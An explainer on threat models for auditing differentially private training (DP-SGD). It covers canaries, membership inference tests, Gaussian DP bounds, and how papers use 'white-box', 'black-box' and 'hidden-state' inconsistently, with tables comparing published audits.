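# Threat models for privacy auditing of machine learning: what the auditor sees and what the auditor may alter

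## What does a privacy audit measure, and what does its threat model fix?

In a privacy audit, a researcher attacks a machine learning training procedure to measure how much the resulting models reveal about a single record in the training data. Companies and hospitals train neural networks on medical images, email and text messages, and these networks often have enough capacity to memorise details of individual examples. Attackers can exploit this to work out from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data, or to recover pieces of the data itself.

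The usual defence is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the outcome of a computation. For neural networks, the standard way to get it is DP-SGD, a noisy variant of ordinary training. DP comes with a proof, and an audit supplies a measurement to compare with it. The measurement is a single number that depends heavily on what the auditor could see and do. An auditor who watches every step of training and alters the computations will usually get a higher number than one who adds one unusual photograph to the dataset and later downloads the finished model. The assumptions about the auditor's powers are the audit's threat model.

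### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Two such datasets are called neighbours, and the bound holds whichever of them is D. At ε = 1, adding one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case meaning of such a guarantee dubious. Experimenters usually fix δ at around 10⁻⁵ and report only ε. Some authors instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by the replacement of one record. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the two kinds of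 guarantee differ by roughly a factor of two in ε.

ε limits how well an observer of the output can guess whether a record was in the dataset. If a fair coin decides whether the record is included and δ = 0, the observer guesses right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*). This bound is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

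DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method for training neural networks. In ordinary training, each step takes a random batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in parameter space along which the model's error on that example grows fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that is too long and then adds random noise to the sum. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, write the update as

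θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / |Bₜ|) · ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x), C) + Zₜ ), with Zₜ drawn from N(0, σ²C² I),

where the sum runs over the examples x in the batch Bₜ. Here θₜ stands for the model's parameters at step t, η for the learning rate and ℓ for the loss, the measure of error. The clipping function is clip(g, C) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖): it leaves a gradient alone if its length is at most C and otherwise shrinks it to length C. One record can therefore shift the sum by at most C, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC in every coordinate blurs the shift. The ratio of noise to signal is σ whatever the value of C, and σ is the dial that trades accuracy for privacy.

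### A ceiling from the proof, a floor from the attack

Privacy accounting calculates ε from σ, the number of steps and the batch sampling rate. It bounds the leakage of one noisy step, tightens that bound to reflect the random choice of batches, and then combines the steps. The result, the theoretical ε, is an upper bound on leakage. If the proof is right and the code matches it, no existing or future attack can exceed this bound.

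That ceiling does not show how far below it the true leakage lies. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) notes that the crudest accounting, which adds up the ε of every step, gives values far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, a sharper method that could prove values below 10 for the same algorithm. The reduction came entirely from a better proof, and for some years it was reasonable to hope that the proofs would keep improving.

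If an auditor can tell models trained with a record from models trained without it more reliably than ε = 3 permits, then the training procedure does not satisfy ε = 3. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on ε, called the empirical ε. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attack might have succeeded. When the lower bound is close to the proven upper bound, the audit is tight, and the two bounds together give a close estimate of the true ε. When the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is a mistake in the proof, a bug in the code or, occasionally, a statistical fluke. Finding bugs was an early motive for auditing and remains one of the best.

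Modi and colleagues write down the quantity that both sides are trying to reach. For a training procedure A and a fixed δ, the true privacy parameter is

ε* = ln sup ( (Pr[A(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] ),

where the supremum (in effect the largest value) runs over all neighbouring datasets and all events E that an observer could check. An auditor cannot search all of that. The auditor tries one dataset, one planted record and a few tests, and so arrives at ε* or somewhere below it. The formula also shows where the threat model comes in. It settles which planted records are admissible, and which events are checkable at all: an event that depends on the model at step 50 is of no use to someone who sees only the model at the end.

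### An audit, step by step

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) was the first paper to audit DP-SGD by planting data and counting errors, and most later audits follow the same outline. The auditor starts with a dataset D and a canary, a planted example that should be easy to detect. A mislabelled photograph is a common choice, since only a model that has memorised it will predict its assigned label. Adding the canary to D gives the neighbouring dataset D′.

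The auditor then trains many models on D and many on D′, which takes a lot of compute. Each run uses fresh randomness, because one outcome is not enough to support a claim about probabilities. The auditor scores each run for how closely it resembles a run with the canary. An auditor who holds only the finished model usually uses the model's loss on the canary as the score, where a low loss suggests that the canary was in the training data. An auditor who reads the noisy sums during training can do better by measuring how far each sum extends in the direction of the canary's gradient.

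The auditor then picks a threshold and guesses "present" for every run on one side of it. Auditors often choose the threshold on the same runs that later supply the error counts, though strictly speaking this invalidates the bound. The guess is a membership inference attack, Shokri and colleagues' 2017 term for any attempt to decide whether a record belonged to a training set. It is a hypothesis test with two kinds of error. The false positive rate α is the share of runs without the canary for which the auditor guesses "present", and the false negative rate β is the share of runs with the canary for which the auditor guesses "absent".

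DP ties these two rates together. Take S to be the set of outcomes that lead the auditor to guess "present". Its probability is 1 − β when the canary is in the data and α when it is not, so the definition requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ. Solving for ε, and doing the same for the guess "absent", gives

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − β − δ)/α), ln((1 − α − δ)/β), 0 }.

When δ is negligible, the first term is the logarithm of the true positive rate over the false positive rate, which is why auditors care so much about attacks with very few false positives. An attack that detects the canary in only one run out of ten, but almost never raises a false alarm, can prove a larger privacy loss than one that is right 80% of the time whether or not the canary is present.

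The rates in the formula are true probabilities, which the auditor can only estimate from counts. Most audits use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to find the range of probabilities compatible with an observed count. The auditor replaces α and β with the upper ends of their intervals, which makes the resulting ε a lower bound at a stated level of confidence.

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models without the canary and 500 with it, sets δ = 10⁻⁵, and guesses "present" for 5 of the first group and 250 of the second. The raw rates are α = 0.01 and β = 0.5. The first term gives ln(0.5/0.01) = ln 50, or about 3.9, and the second gives about 0.7. The larger value, 3.9, is the uncorrected bound. To correct for sampling error, Jagielski and colleagues divide the permitted error equally between the two confidence intervals, which at 95% confidence leaves 2.5% for each. Five false positives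 in 500 are compatible with a rate as high as 0.0232, and 250 detections in 500 with a rate as low as 0.455. The corrected bound is ln(0.455/0.0232), or about 3.0.

About nine-tenths of that loss comes from the false positives, because five events are too few to estimate a rare probability precisely. The result of 3.0 would be strong evidence of a bug if the theoretical ε of this training run were 2. If the theoretical ε were 8, the true value could lie anywhere from 3 to 8.

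The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can establish, however good the attack is. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 500 flawless trials on each side can establish at most ε = 4.54 at 99% confidence, and *Adversary Instantiation*, by Nasr and colleagues, reports a limit of 5.60 with 1,000 trials. To establish ε = 8 this way at 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 11,000 runs on each side without a mistake. Nasr and colleagues used 3,000 hours of GPU time for one of their simpler attacks on small image and shopping datasets, with 1,000 trials per configuration, so this approach is impractical for a large language model.

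### Gaussian DP as a second route

One solution is to assume more about the shape of the noise. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy directly through the hypothesis test. An algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if distinguishing D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) by a single draw. These distributions are bell curves of the same width whose centres are μ apart. At μ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer learns nothing.

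The definition suits DP-SGD, whose noise is Gaussian to begin with. If a canary with a gradient of the full length C enters every batch, then along the canary's direction each noisy sum has its centre shifted by C and a standard deviation of σC, so one step has μ = 1/σ. Steps combine by the square root of the sum of squares, and T steps give μ = √T/σ. With σ = 10 and 100 steps, μ is 1. The conversion to the usual parameters is

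δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4.

An auditor can run this backwards. For two unit Gaussians that lie μ apart, no test with false positive rate α can have a false negative rate below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). Rearranged, any observed pair of error rates implies

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

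again with the Clopper-Pearson upper limits in place of the raw rates. The limits from the worked example, 0.0232 and 0.545, give μ ≥ 1.88, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ converts to an ε of about 9.3.

So the same 1,000 models and the same guesses yield 3.0 by one route and 9.3 by the other. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the definition of DP is largely about very rare outcomes, which 500 runs will almost never produce, and the first route counts only outcomes that occurred in those runs. The second infers the probability of rare outcomes from the common ones, much as one can estimate how many people are over two metres tall from the average and spread of a small sample. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got a tight estimate from 1,000 observations in a case where the Gaussian assumption holds exactly, while the direct route needed 100 million. They also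 describe an attack on a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1. At the attack's false positive rate of about 0.23, no other attack can make fewer errors, yet the direct formula gives only ε = 0.3.

The bound is only as reliable as the assumption that the mechanism follows the Gaussian curve. DP-SGD with randomly drawn batches does so only approximately, and Modi and colleagues warn that the extrapolation can inflate the result.

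### Many canaries in a single run

Planting many canaries at once also saves effort. Steinke and colleagues flip a separate fair coin for each of m canaries to decide whether it goes into the training set. They train one model, score every canary, guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest. If training satisfies DP with parameter ε, the number of correct guesses out of r is no better than the number of wins in r independent bets, each won with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), apart from a small correction for δ. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude at 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6 (ignoring δ). The coins must be separate because, if all m canaries went in or stayed out together, the two datasets would differ by m records, DP would allow m times the leakage, and the auditor would have to divide the result by m.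 *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) criticises earlier work that planted several canaries and left out this penalty.

Such an audit needs only one training run, so it may be the only practical kind for large models, but it tends to give looser bounds. Steinke and colleagues got an empirical ε of 1.8 where the theoretical value was 4, even with access to all the intermediate models. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since narrowed the gap. Earlier methods reduced each canary's score to a yes or a no. This one keeps the scores and fits one Gaussian to those of the canaries included in training and another to those of the canaries left out. At a theoretical ε of 8, it reaches about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. Its auditor, too, has access throughout training and reads the noisy gradients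 at every step.

### What the auditor sees and what the auditor may alter

The proof behind the theoretical ε covers an adversary who receives the model after every step and chooses the canary's gradient outright. Few real attackers have either power. *Adversary Instantiation* explains that theorists grant both because they lack a general way to prove a tighter bound for deep networks without them. The proof adds up the leakage from each step, which treats every step's output as public, and it works with gradients because DP-SGD clips them and adds noise to them.

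An auditor may have either, both or neither of these two powers. Modi and colleagues describe threat models along these two axes, partly to avoid the labels "white-box" and "black-box", which the literature uses inconsistently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction, using the terms "model visibility" and "canary type".

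The first axis is what the auditor sees. In a full-state audit, the auditor sees the model, or the noisy update, at every training step. In a hidden-state audit, the auditor has access only to the final model, either with its complete weights or only through queries.

The second axis is what the auditor may alter. With an input-space canary, the auditor chooses a raw example and its label, such as the pixels of an image and the word "truck", and training computes the gradient as usual. That gradient changes as the model changes, and its norm may be well below the clipping norm C. Cebere and colleagues found that the norm of a canary's gradient varied during training and between network architectures. With a gradient-space canary, the auditor directly chooses any gradient whose norm is at most C. A common choice is C in one coordinate and zero in all the others. The auditor need not show that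 any image or sentence would produce such a gradient.

| | Input-space canary | Gradient-space canary |
|---|---|---|
| **Full state** | A participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, plants a strange photo on their own phone and reads every version of the model that comes back. The phone's software computes the gradient. | A participant in the same scheme rewrites the software, sends in a made-up gradient and reads every update. An engineer who tests DP-SGD code for bugs can do the same in-house. |
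| **Hidden state** | An outsider gets one mislabelled photo into the training set and, months later, downloads the finished model and checks its loss on that photo. | A researcher fixes a sequence of gradients before training starts, has the training code add them in, and afterwards compares only the first and last values of one parameter. |

The people in the table are illustrations. In most published audits, the same person trains and audits the model and could look at anything on the machine, so "hidden state" is a rule the researcher follows when computing the scores. The lower right cell is the clearest case, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory could insert gradients into a training run but not observe it. Researchers use that setting to isolate the effect of hiding the intermediate models, without the difficulty of finding a good training example.

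A threat model includes more than these two axes. Cebere and colleagues, for instance, let their hidden-state auditor know the network's architecture, its initial parameters, the rest of the dataset and which examples went into each batch. Audits also differ in whether training uses the canary at every step (an insertion period of k = 1), at every fifth step, or only once. Some let the auditor design the whole dataset rather than only plant a single canary, as Nasr and colleagues did in the most powerful of their six attacks of 2021.

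The full-state, gradient-space auditor can do everything the other three can. A lower bound from any of the four settings therefore also holds in this strongest one, and the theoretical ε, which covers the strongest setting, is an upper bound for all four. But a lower bound from the strongest setting may not hold in the weaker ones, so a tight audit that inserts gradients and observes every intermediate model does not show how much the outsider with the mislabelled photo can learn. If that outsider's audit gives an ε of 0.3 and the theoretical ε is 4, the result alone does not show whether the restrictions protect the record or the outsider chose a poor photo.

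## Why do "white-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers?

Papers use the terms differently because some treat the training algorithm as the box and others treat the trained model as the box. Both usages fit the software-testing definition, in which a black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also uses its internals. In most papers on auditing DP-SGD, the box is the training algorithm, which takes in data and outputs a model. Someone who downloads the finished model, weights included, sees only the output and so counts as a black-box attacker. Much of the wider literature on membership inference counts the same person as white-box, because there the box is the trained model, which takes in an image, for example, and outputs a prediction, so the weights are internal.

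Annamalai and colleagues point out that "black-box" can mean query access to a model in one field and access to a fixed set of generated records in work on synthetic data. An auditor also interferes with training, so in audits "black-box" and "white-box" have to describe both what the auditor sees and what the auditor changes.

### The labels in audits of DP-SGD

*Tight Auditing* defines three threat models and calls two of them white-box. In both, the auditor reads the noisy gradient and the model's parameters at every update, but in one the auditor inserts gradient canaries and in the other input-space canaries. The black-box auditor inserts one example before training starts and sees the model only after training ends. A reader who knows only that an audit was "white-box" therefore cannot tell whether the auditor had to produce a real example.

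Two later accounts of this work omit the setting with input-space canaries and full visibility. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, credit Nasr and colleagues with two main threat models, white-box access with injected gradients and black-box access "with input space canaries". Nasr and colleagues had used that phrase for a white-box setting. Annamalai and colleagues sort the literature into a grid and list only one paper in the cell for planted examples with visible intermediate models, where they call for more work. They leave *Tight Auditing* out of that cell, although Nasr and colleagues ran that test.

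*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an auditor who inserts examples and sees nothing from before the last training step. In different passages, the paper says this auditor sees the algorithm's outputs (meaning the trained model), the final model's output, or the final weights. These descriptions differ on whether the auditor sees the weights or only the model's outputs, which is itself a distinction between white-box and black-box access. The choice makes little difference to the paper's experiments because they score each canary by its loss, which anyone can compute from the probability the model gives to the canary's label. It would matter to a company deciding whether to release weights or only a query service.

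Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind "white-box" vary, and they loosely describe it as having fewer restrictions, such as access to intermediate models or the ability to inject gradients. The audit by Cebere and colleagues is hard to classify because its auditor injects gradients but sees only the final model. It would be white-box by this description, yet Boglioni and colleagues discuss it as a partial relaxation of auditing the last model. Liu and colleagues, half of whom also worked on Boglioni and colleagues' metagradient paper, place it in an "alternative black-box setting", although their abstract describes the black-box setting as one where nobody can manipulate gradients. Cebere and colleagues call it a hidden-state audit.

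### Not knowing the algorithm

Statisticians who test DP claims use "black-box" in another sense. In *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025) use it for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the algorithm under test. Their auditor runs the algorithm many times on two neighbouring datasets, estimates the two output distributions, and uses them to estimate how well the best possible test could tell them apart. They contrast this with audits tailored to DP-SGD. Shi and Ma (2025) make the same distinction in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*. Their white-box auditor has access to the algorithm's internal workings, while their black-box auditor observes only its outputs on selected datasets. The black-box setting is meant for users and regulators who want to check a proprietary system.

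By this standard, many "black-box" audits of DP-SGD are not black-box. Nasr and colleagues describe their main advance as "opening the black box", meaning that they use what they know about the noise in DP-SGD. They apply the same method in their black-box threat model, where they convert error rates into ε using a curve computed for DP-SGD, so their black-box audit also depends on that knowledge. Both phrases are accurate, because "black-box threat model" describes what the auditor sees of a training run, while "opening the black box" refers to what the auditor knows about the algorithm.

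Knowledge of the algorithm also affects what an auditor can prove. Shi and Ma show that an auditor who assumes nothing about the two output distributions cannot keep both false accusations and missed violations rare, however many outputs the auditor collects. If the auditor wrongly accuses compliant algorithms at most 5% of the time, some non-compliant algorithms, including flagrantly non-compliant ones, will pass about 95% of the time. For example, the record might determine a pattern in the far decimal places of the output, and no finite sample would reveal that pattern to an auditor who did not know where to look.

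The result changes if the auditor may assume a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that the higher the output, the more it favors one particular dataset over the other. Gaussian noise of fixed variance has this property. Under that assumption, Shi and Ma's auditor can keep false accusations rare and, as the sample grows, become less likely to miss a violation of a given size. Audits that rely on Gaussian DP also gain from an assumption, but theirs is stronger and the gain is larger.

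An auditor who knows nothing about the algorithm may still control the data completely. Askin and colleagues take the pair of datasets as given and leave its selection to other work, so their method allows an auditor to design both datasets from scratch. Annamalai and colleagues therefore place this work under "final model" and "dataset canary" in their grid, even though its title contains "Black-Box". They reserve the nickname "Black-box" for a different cell, the one with a final model and a single planted example.

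### "Hidden state" varies too

The term "hidden state" indicates what the auditor cannot see, but its meaning also varies between papers. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) studies how much DP-SGD reveals when one record replaces another, and distinguishes three adversaries. The white-box adversary has access to the intermediate models. The hidden-state adversary has access only to the final model but may still perturb the inputs to intermediate models. The black-box adversary inserts canaries at the start and tracks how the finished model responds to them. The main difference between the hidden-state and black-box adversaries is that the hidden-state adversary can interfere during training. As Modi and colleagues use the term, "hidden state" does not specify whether the adversary can interfere.

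The experiments in *Beyond Membership* do not follow these definitions closely. In three of its five scenarios, the adversary replaces a natural record before training and later compares the final model's logits (its raw scores for each class) on the old and new records. That matches the paper's definition of black-box, but the paper labels all three scenarios hidden-state. In another scenario, the adversary designs the whole dataset. The paper labels this scenario "visible-state", its other name for white-box, but describes an adversary who observes only the final gradients, not the intermediate updates.

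Attacks that begin with a practice run are borderline cases, and papers label them differently. Modi and colleagues test a defence that removes unusual examples during training against an attacker who first watches a separate holdout model train. The attacker records how large the gradients are in each pass over the data, then plants 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape removal. Modi and colleagues call this attack full-state. Pradhan and colleagues track every parameter through a practice run and put the canary gradient in the one that changes least, but they call their attack hidden-state.

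It makes more sense to let "state" refer only to the run under audit. Anyone with similar data and a GPU can train a practice model and watch every step, but this doesn't directly show whether a particular record was in someone else's training set. Under this definition, the attack with 500 gradients is a hidden-state attack as long as the attacker guesses using only the final model of the audited run.

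### Two axes in place of one word

In all these usages, a single term covers what the auditor sees, what the auditor may alter and what the auditor knows about the algorithm. Even with only two options for each, there are eight combinations, and "white-box" and "black-box" can distinguish only two.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" survived partly because, for a while, most audits of DP-SGD used one of two combinations of what the auditor sees and what the auditor alters. Annamalai and colleagues searched the literature in January 2025, and their grid lists twelve papers that combine a final model with a planted example and eight that combine intermediate models with planted gradients, with several papers in both groups. The other two combinations, intermediate models with a planted example and a final model with planted gradients, have one paper each. When nearly everyone who sees the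 intermediate models also injects gradients, using "white-box" for both powers together does little harm. The labels became inadequate once researchers began to remove one power at a time.

Modi and colleagues use two axes to separate what the auditor sees from what the auditor may alter. In their terms, a hidden-state auditor gets the final model's weights, and a gradient-space attack targets the gradient signal a canary would produce. The third question, about knowledge of the algorithm, mostly doesn't arise because everyone in this part of the literature knows that the algorithm is DP-SGD.

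The classification by Annamalai and colleagues differs from that of Modi and colleagues mainly in its types of canary. Besides sample canaries (their term for planted examples) and gradient canaries, it includes dataset canaries, which are entire training sets designed by the auditor. It therefore has six cells instead of four. Separating out dataset canaries is useful because a dataset built to expose one record can ruin the model's accuracy, and no developer would train on it. Modi and colleagues let the dataset vary in their formula for empirical privacy, but their two axes do not show whether an auditor chose it.

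The two papers also define a gradient canary differently. Annamalai and colleagues require the auditor to modify DP-SGD so that it uses a supplied gradient in place of the one it would have computed. "Targeting the gradient signal" is a looser criterion that also covers the method of Nasr and colleagues, who adjust an image's pixels until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the average gradient of the dataset. The practical test is whether the training code computes the gradient from a raw example. If it does, the canary is an input-space canary, even if the auditor chose the pixels to shape that gradient.

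Annamalai and colleagues also introduce "end-to-end" as a replacement for "black-box", but their use of the new term varies too. By their formal definition, an end-to-end audit leaves the algorithm unmodified and only observes its outputs on specific inputs. Later they count an audit of DP-SGD as end-to-end only if it combines a final model with a sample canary. An audit in which the auditor designs the whole dataset and sees only the final model would meet the formal definition but not the later rule.

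The table translates the labels. Its last column uses the axes of Modi and colleagues and applies them to the audited run only.

| Paper | Label | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may alter | On the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | White-box, gradient canaries | Noisy gradients and parameters at every step | A gradient at every step | Full state, gradient space |
| Nasr and colleagues | White-box, input-space canaries | Noisy gradients and parameters at every step | A training example, possibly a new one at each step | Full state, input space |
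| Nasr and colleagues | Black-box | The finished model | One example, before training | Hidden state, input space |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Black-box, last-iterate | The finished model, described as outputs or as weights | A set of examples with optimised pixels | Hidden state, input space |
| Liu and colleagues | Black-box | The finished model, including published weights | A set of ordinary examples | Hidden state, input space |
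| Cebere and colleagues, as classified by Liu and colleagues | Alternative black-box | The finished model | A sequence of gradients prepared before training | Hidden state, gradient space |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Hidden-state | The change in the parameters, or the final logits | A gradient, or one record replaced before training | Hidden state, either space |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Visible-state, or white-box | Gradients throughout by the label, only the final ones by the description | The whole dataset and the gradients it produces | Unclear, gradient space |
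| Modi and colleagues, attack prepared on a holdout model | Full state, gradient space | Every step of the holdout model's training | 500 copies of one gradient | Hidden state if only the final model enters the score, gradient space |
| Annamalai and colleagues | "Black-box", or final model with sample canary | The finished model | One example | Hidden state, input space |
| Askin and colleagues | Black-box | Outputs of an algorithm the auditor need not know | Nothing specified, since the pair of datasets is given | No natural place |
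| Shi and Ma | Black-box | Outputs of an algorithm whose workings the auditor does not know | The choice of datasets | No natural place |

### What the two axes leave unstated

Two audits can share a cell and still make very different assumptions, for example about the form in which the auditor gets the final model. Modi and colleagues define hidden state as access to the final model's weights and mention query access as a weaker case, but they also classify an attack that uses only predicted labels as hidden-state.

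That attack, which Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr designed, queries the model on 18 flipped and shifted versions of an image and records only whether each predicted label is correct. A small classifier then uses the 18 results to guess whether the image was in the training data. Modi and colleagues ran the attack against HAMP, a defence without a DP guarantee that scrambles a model's confidence scores but preserves its predicted label. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 28.5% of the mislabelled images in the training data, which suggests that labels alone can reveal a good deal. Someone who held the weights could run the network without the scrambling step, so HAMP's protection depends even more on the form of access than this result suggests.

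Another unstated assumption concerns the auditor's access to the initial weights. Hidden-state audits with gradient canaries often subtract a parameter's initial value from its final value, so the auditor needs both the first and last models. Modi and colleagues start every run of an experiment from the same weights, because random starting points add variation that makes the canary's effect harder to see. They also cite Jagielski and colleagues, who observed that random starting points lower the empirical ε. Liu and colleagues list a 2024 audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro as black-box, although its models start from worst-case parameters. An audit described as "hidden state, input space" may therefore use initial weights that the auditor does not know, knows or has chosen.

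A seemingly weaker auditor, who sees less of the training run, can still know more about the batches. The white-box auditor of Nasr and colleagues has access to everything except the random noise and the random choice of batches, whereas the hidden-state auditor of Cebere and colleagues knows which examples went into each batch. Random batches lower the theoretical ε only if their composition stays secret, so an auditor who knows the batches needs a theoretical ε calculated without that reduction. Nasr and colleagues avoid the issue in most of their experiments by putting the canary into every batch.

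Pradhan and colleagues raise a related objection to the strongest attack in *Adversary Instantiation*. The attack assumed a learning rate of zero at every step whose batch lacked the canary, and they argue that this discounts the effect of random batches. A full-state, gradient-space audit is therefore the strongest of the four only when the auditors' other knowledge and powers are equal.

Audits also differ in the number and type of canaries they use. Liu and colleagues include experiments in which every training example is a canary, though all of them are ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Boglioni and colleagues optimise the pixels of their canaries by differentiating through an entire training run. Both audits are hidden-state and input-space, and both auditors decide separately for each canary whether to include it. If an auditor instead inserts or omits 500 canaries together,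 as in the holdout attack of Modi and colleagues, the result measures the privacy of the group and can exceed the theoretical ε for one record without indicating an error.

Threat models also differ in when the auditor must commit to a canary. In their full-state tests, Nasr and colleagues craft an input canary for the model's current parameters, so the image can change from step to step. A participant in federated learning could do this by changing the photo on their phone between rounds, but someone who contributes one photo to a hospital's dataset could not, even if the hospital later published every checkpoint.

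Finally, auditors may differ in how much they know about the training settings. Modi and colleagues broke their own defence, but one of their attacks works only if the attacker knows how many examples the defence removes and sizes the groups of canaries to match. When the attack used two small groups of the wrong sizes, the defence removed every canary and the empirical ε fell to zero.

Annamalai and colleagues propose that each audit come with a card stating the DP guarantee, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the batch sampling method, the threat model and the confidence interval. That would help, but a threat model entry of "final model, sample canary" would still leave out most of these assumptions. Pradhan and colleagues come closer to what a reader needs by tabulating what the adversary knows beforehand in each scenario. Their table shows, for example, that adversaries who craft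 gradients know the clipping norm, while those who craft inputs do not.

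## What can an auditor establish who sees every training step?

An auditor who reads every noisy update and chooses the canary's gradient can get close to the theoretical ε on ordinary datasets with only two training runs, because the privacy proof assumes an adversary with the same powers. If the auditor uses real examples instead of chosen gradients, the estimate stays close to the theoretical ε for some networks but falls well below it for others.

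### The adversary in the proof

Privacy accounting treats DP-SGD as a series of T queries to the training data. Each query returns a sum of vectors, each no longer than C, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC in every coordinate. Cebere and colleagues point out that the accounting does not assume a fixed set of data points. It covers any vectors within the length limit, even if they change from one step to the next. Clipping enforces only that limit, so the accounting also covers gradients that no photograph could produce.

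The proof combines the T steps by composition, which allows the adversary to see the noisy gradient sum from every step. Publishing every model reveals the same information, because anyone can subtract θₜ₊₁ from θₜ and multiply by |Bₜ|/η to recover the noisy sum. Few attackers see every model outside federated learning, where participants do receive the updates. But a full-state audit with gradient canaries tests the theoretical ε under the proof's own assumptions, so if the audit measures a smaller ε, the gap cannot be due to the auditor having fewer powers than the proof assumes.

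### The projection test

Suppose the canary's gradient has length C and points along the unit vector u. At each step the auditor projects the noisy sum onto u to get a single number. If the other gradients have no component along u, that number comes from N(0, σ²C²) without the canary and from N(C, σ²C²) with it, which gives the earlier μ = 1/σ per step. The auditor loses no information by ignoring the directions orthogonal to u, because the canary adds nothing there and the noise there is independent of the noise along u.

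If the canary enters every batch, the auditor adds up the projections from all T steps. The shifts add up to TC. The standard deviation of the noise grows only to √T · σC, because independent errors partly cancel. Therefore

μ = TC / (√T · σC) = √T/σ,

which is also what composition gives for T such steps. In this idealised case, the attack extracts everything the proof allows. (If nothing else moves the canary's coordinate, the same total also survives in the difference between the first and last models.)

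With C = 1, σ = 10 and T = 100, a single projection has a standard deviation of 10 and is centred on 0 or 1, so the best guess from one step is right 52% of the time. The sum of 100 projections has a standard deviation of 100 and is centred on 0 or 100, which gives μ = 1 and an ε of about 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. One step has an ε of about 0.34 at the same δ. Crudely adding up the ε and δ of all 100 steps would give an ε of about 34 at δ = 10⁻³.

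The best guess from the whole run is still right only 69% of the time, although a guarantee of ε = 4.38 with δ = 0 would permit nearly 99%. For Gaussian noise, ε is high because of rare runs in which the sum lands far out in one tail and makes the answer almost certain, and this affects how an auditor should turn error rates into a bound. With the threshold at 50, halfway between the centres, both error rates are 31%, and the direct formula from the definition of DP gives a bound of 0.8. With the threshold at 200, the false positive rate is 2.3%, the false negative rate is 84%, and the formula gives 1.9. To reach 4.38 this way, the auditor would need a threshold near 488, which only about one in two million runs without the canary would exceed.

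The Gaussian formula gives μ = 1 at any of these thresholds. Nasr and colleagues prove this property in *Tight Auditing* and treat it as a practical advantage, because an auditor with enough observations does not have to set some aside to find a good threshold.

### The six adversaries of 2021

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues built six attacks of increasing strength to find out which of the adversary's assumed powers account for the leakage. In each attack, an algorithm called the crafter prepares two neighbouring datasets, and a second algorithm, the distinguisher, guesses which one the trainer used. They trained the networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or Purchase (customers' shopping records).

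| Attack | What the auditor plants | What the auditor sees | Reported empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | A random real example | Answers to queries of the final model | 0.31 at a theoretical 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Static poison | An example altered to raise the loss of practice models | The final model | Higher than API access on all three datasets |
| Intermediate poison | The same kind of example | Every model | 0.25 at a theoretical 2 (Purchase) |
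| Adaptive poison | A new example at each step | Every model | 0.37 at a theoretical 2 (Purchase) |
| Gradient | A chosen gradient | Every model | 0.3 at a theoretical 1 |
| Dataset | A chosen gradient in a hostile dataset | Every model | 3.6 at a theoretical 4 |

In the adaptive attack, the auditor checks the loss on an example held out of training. At each step, the crafter makes a different example, designed so that training on it will lower the loss on the held-out one. In the gradient attack, the auditor watches the early steps, picks the parameters that move least, and pushes half of them up and half down. The total push has length C, and the distinguisher looks for this pattern in later updates.

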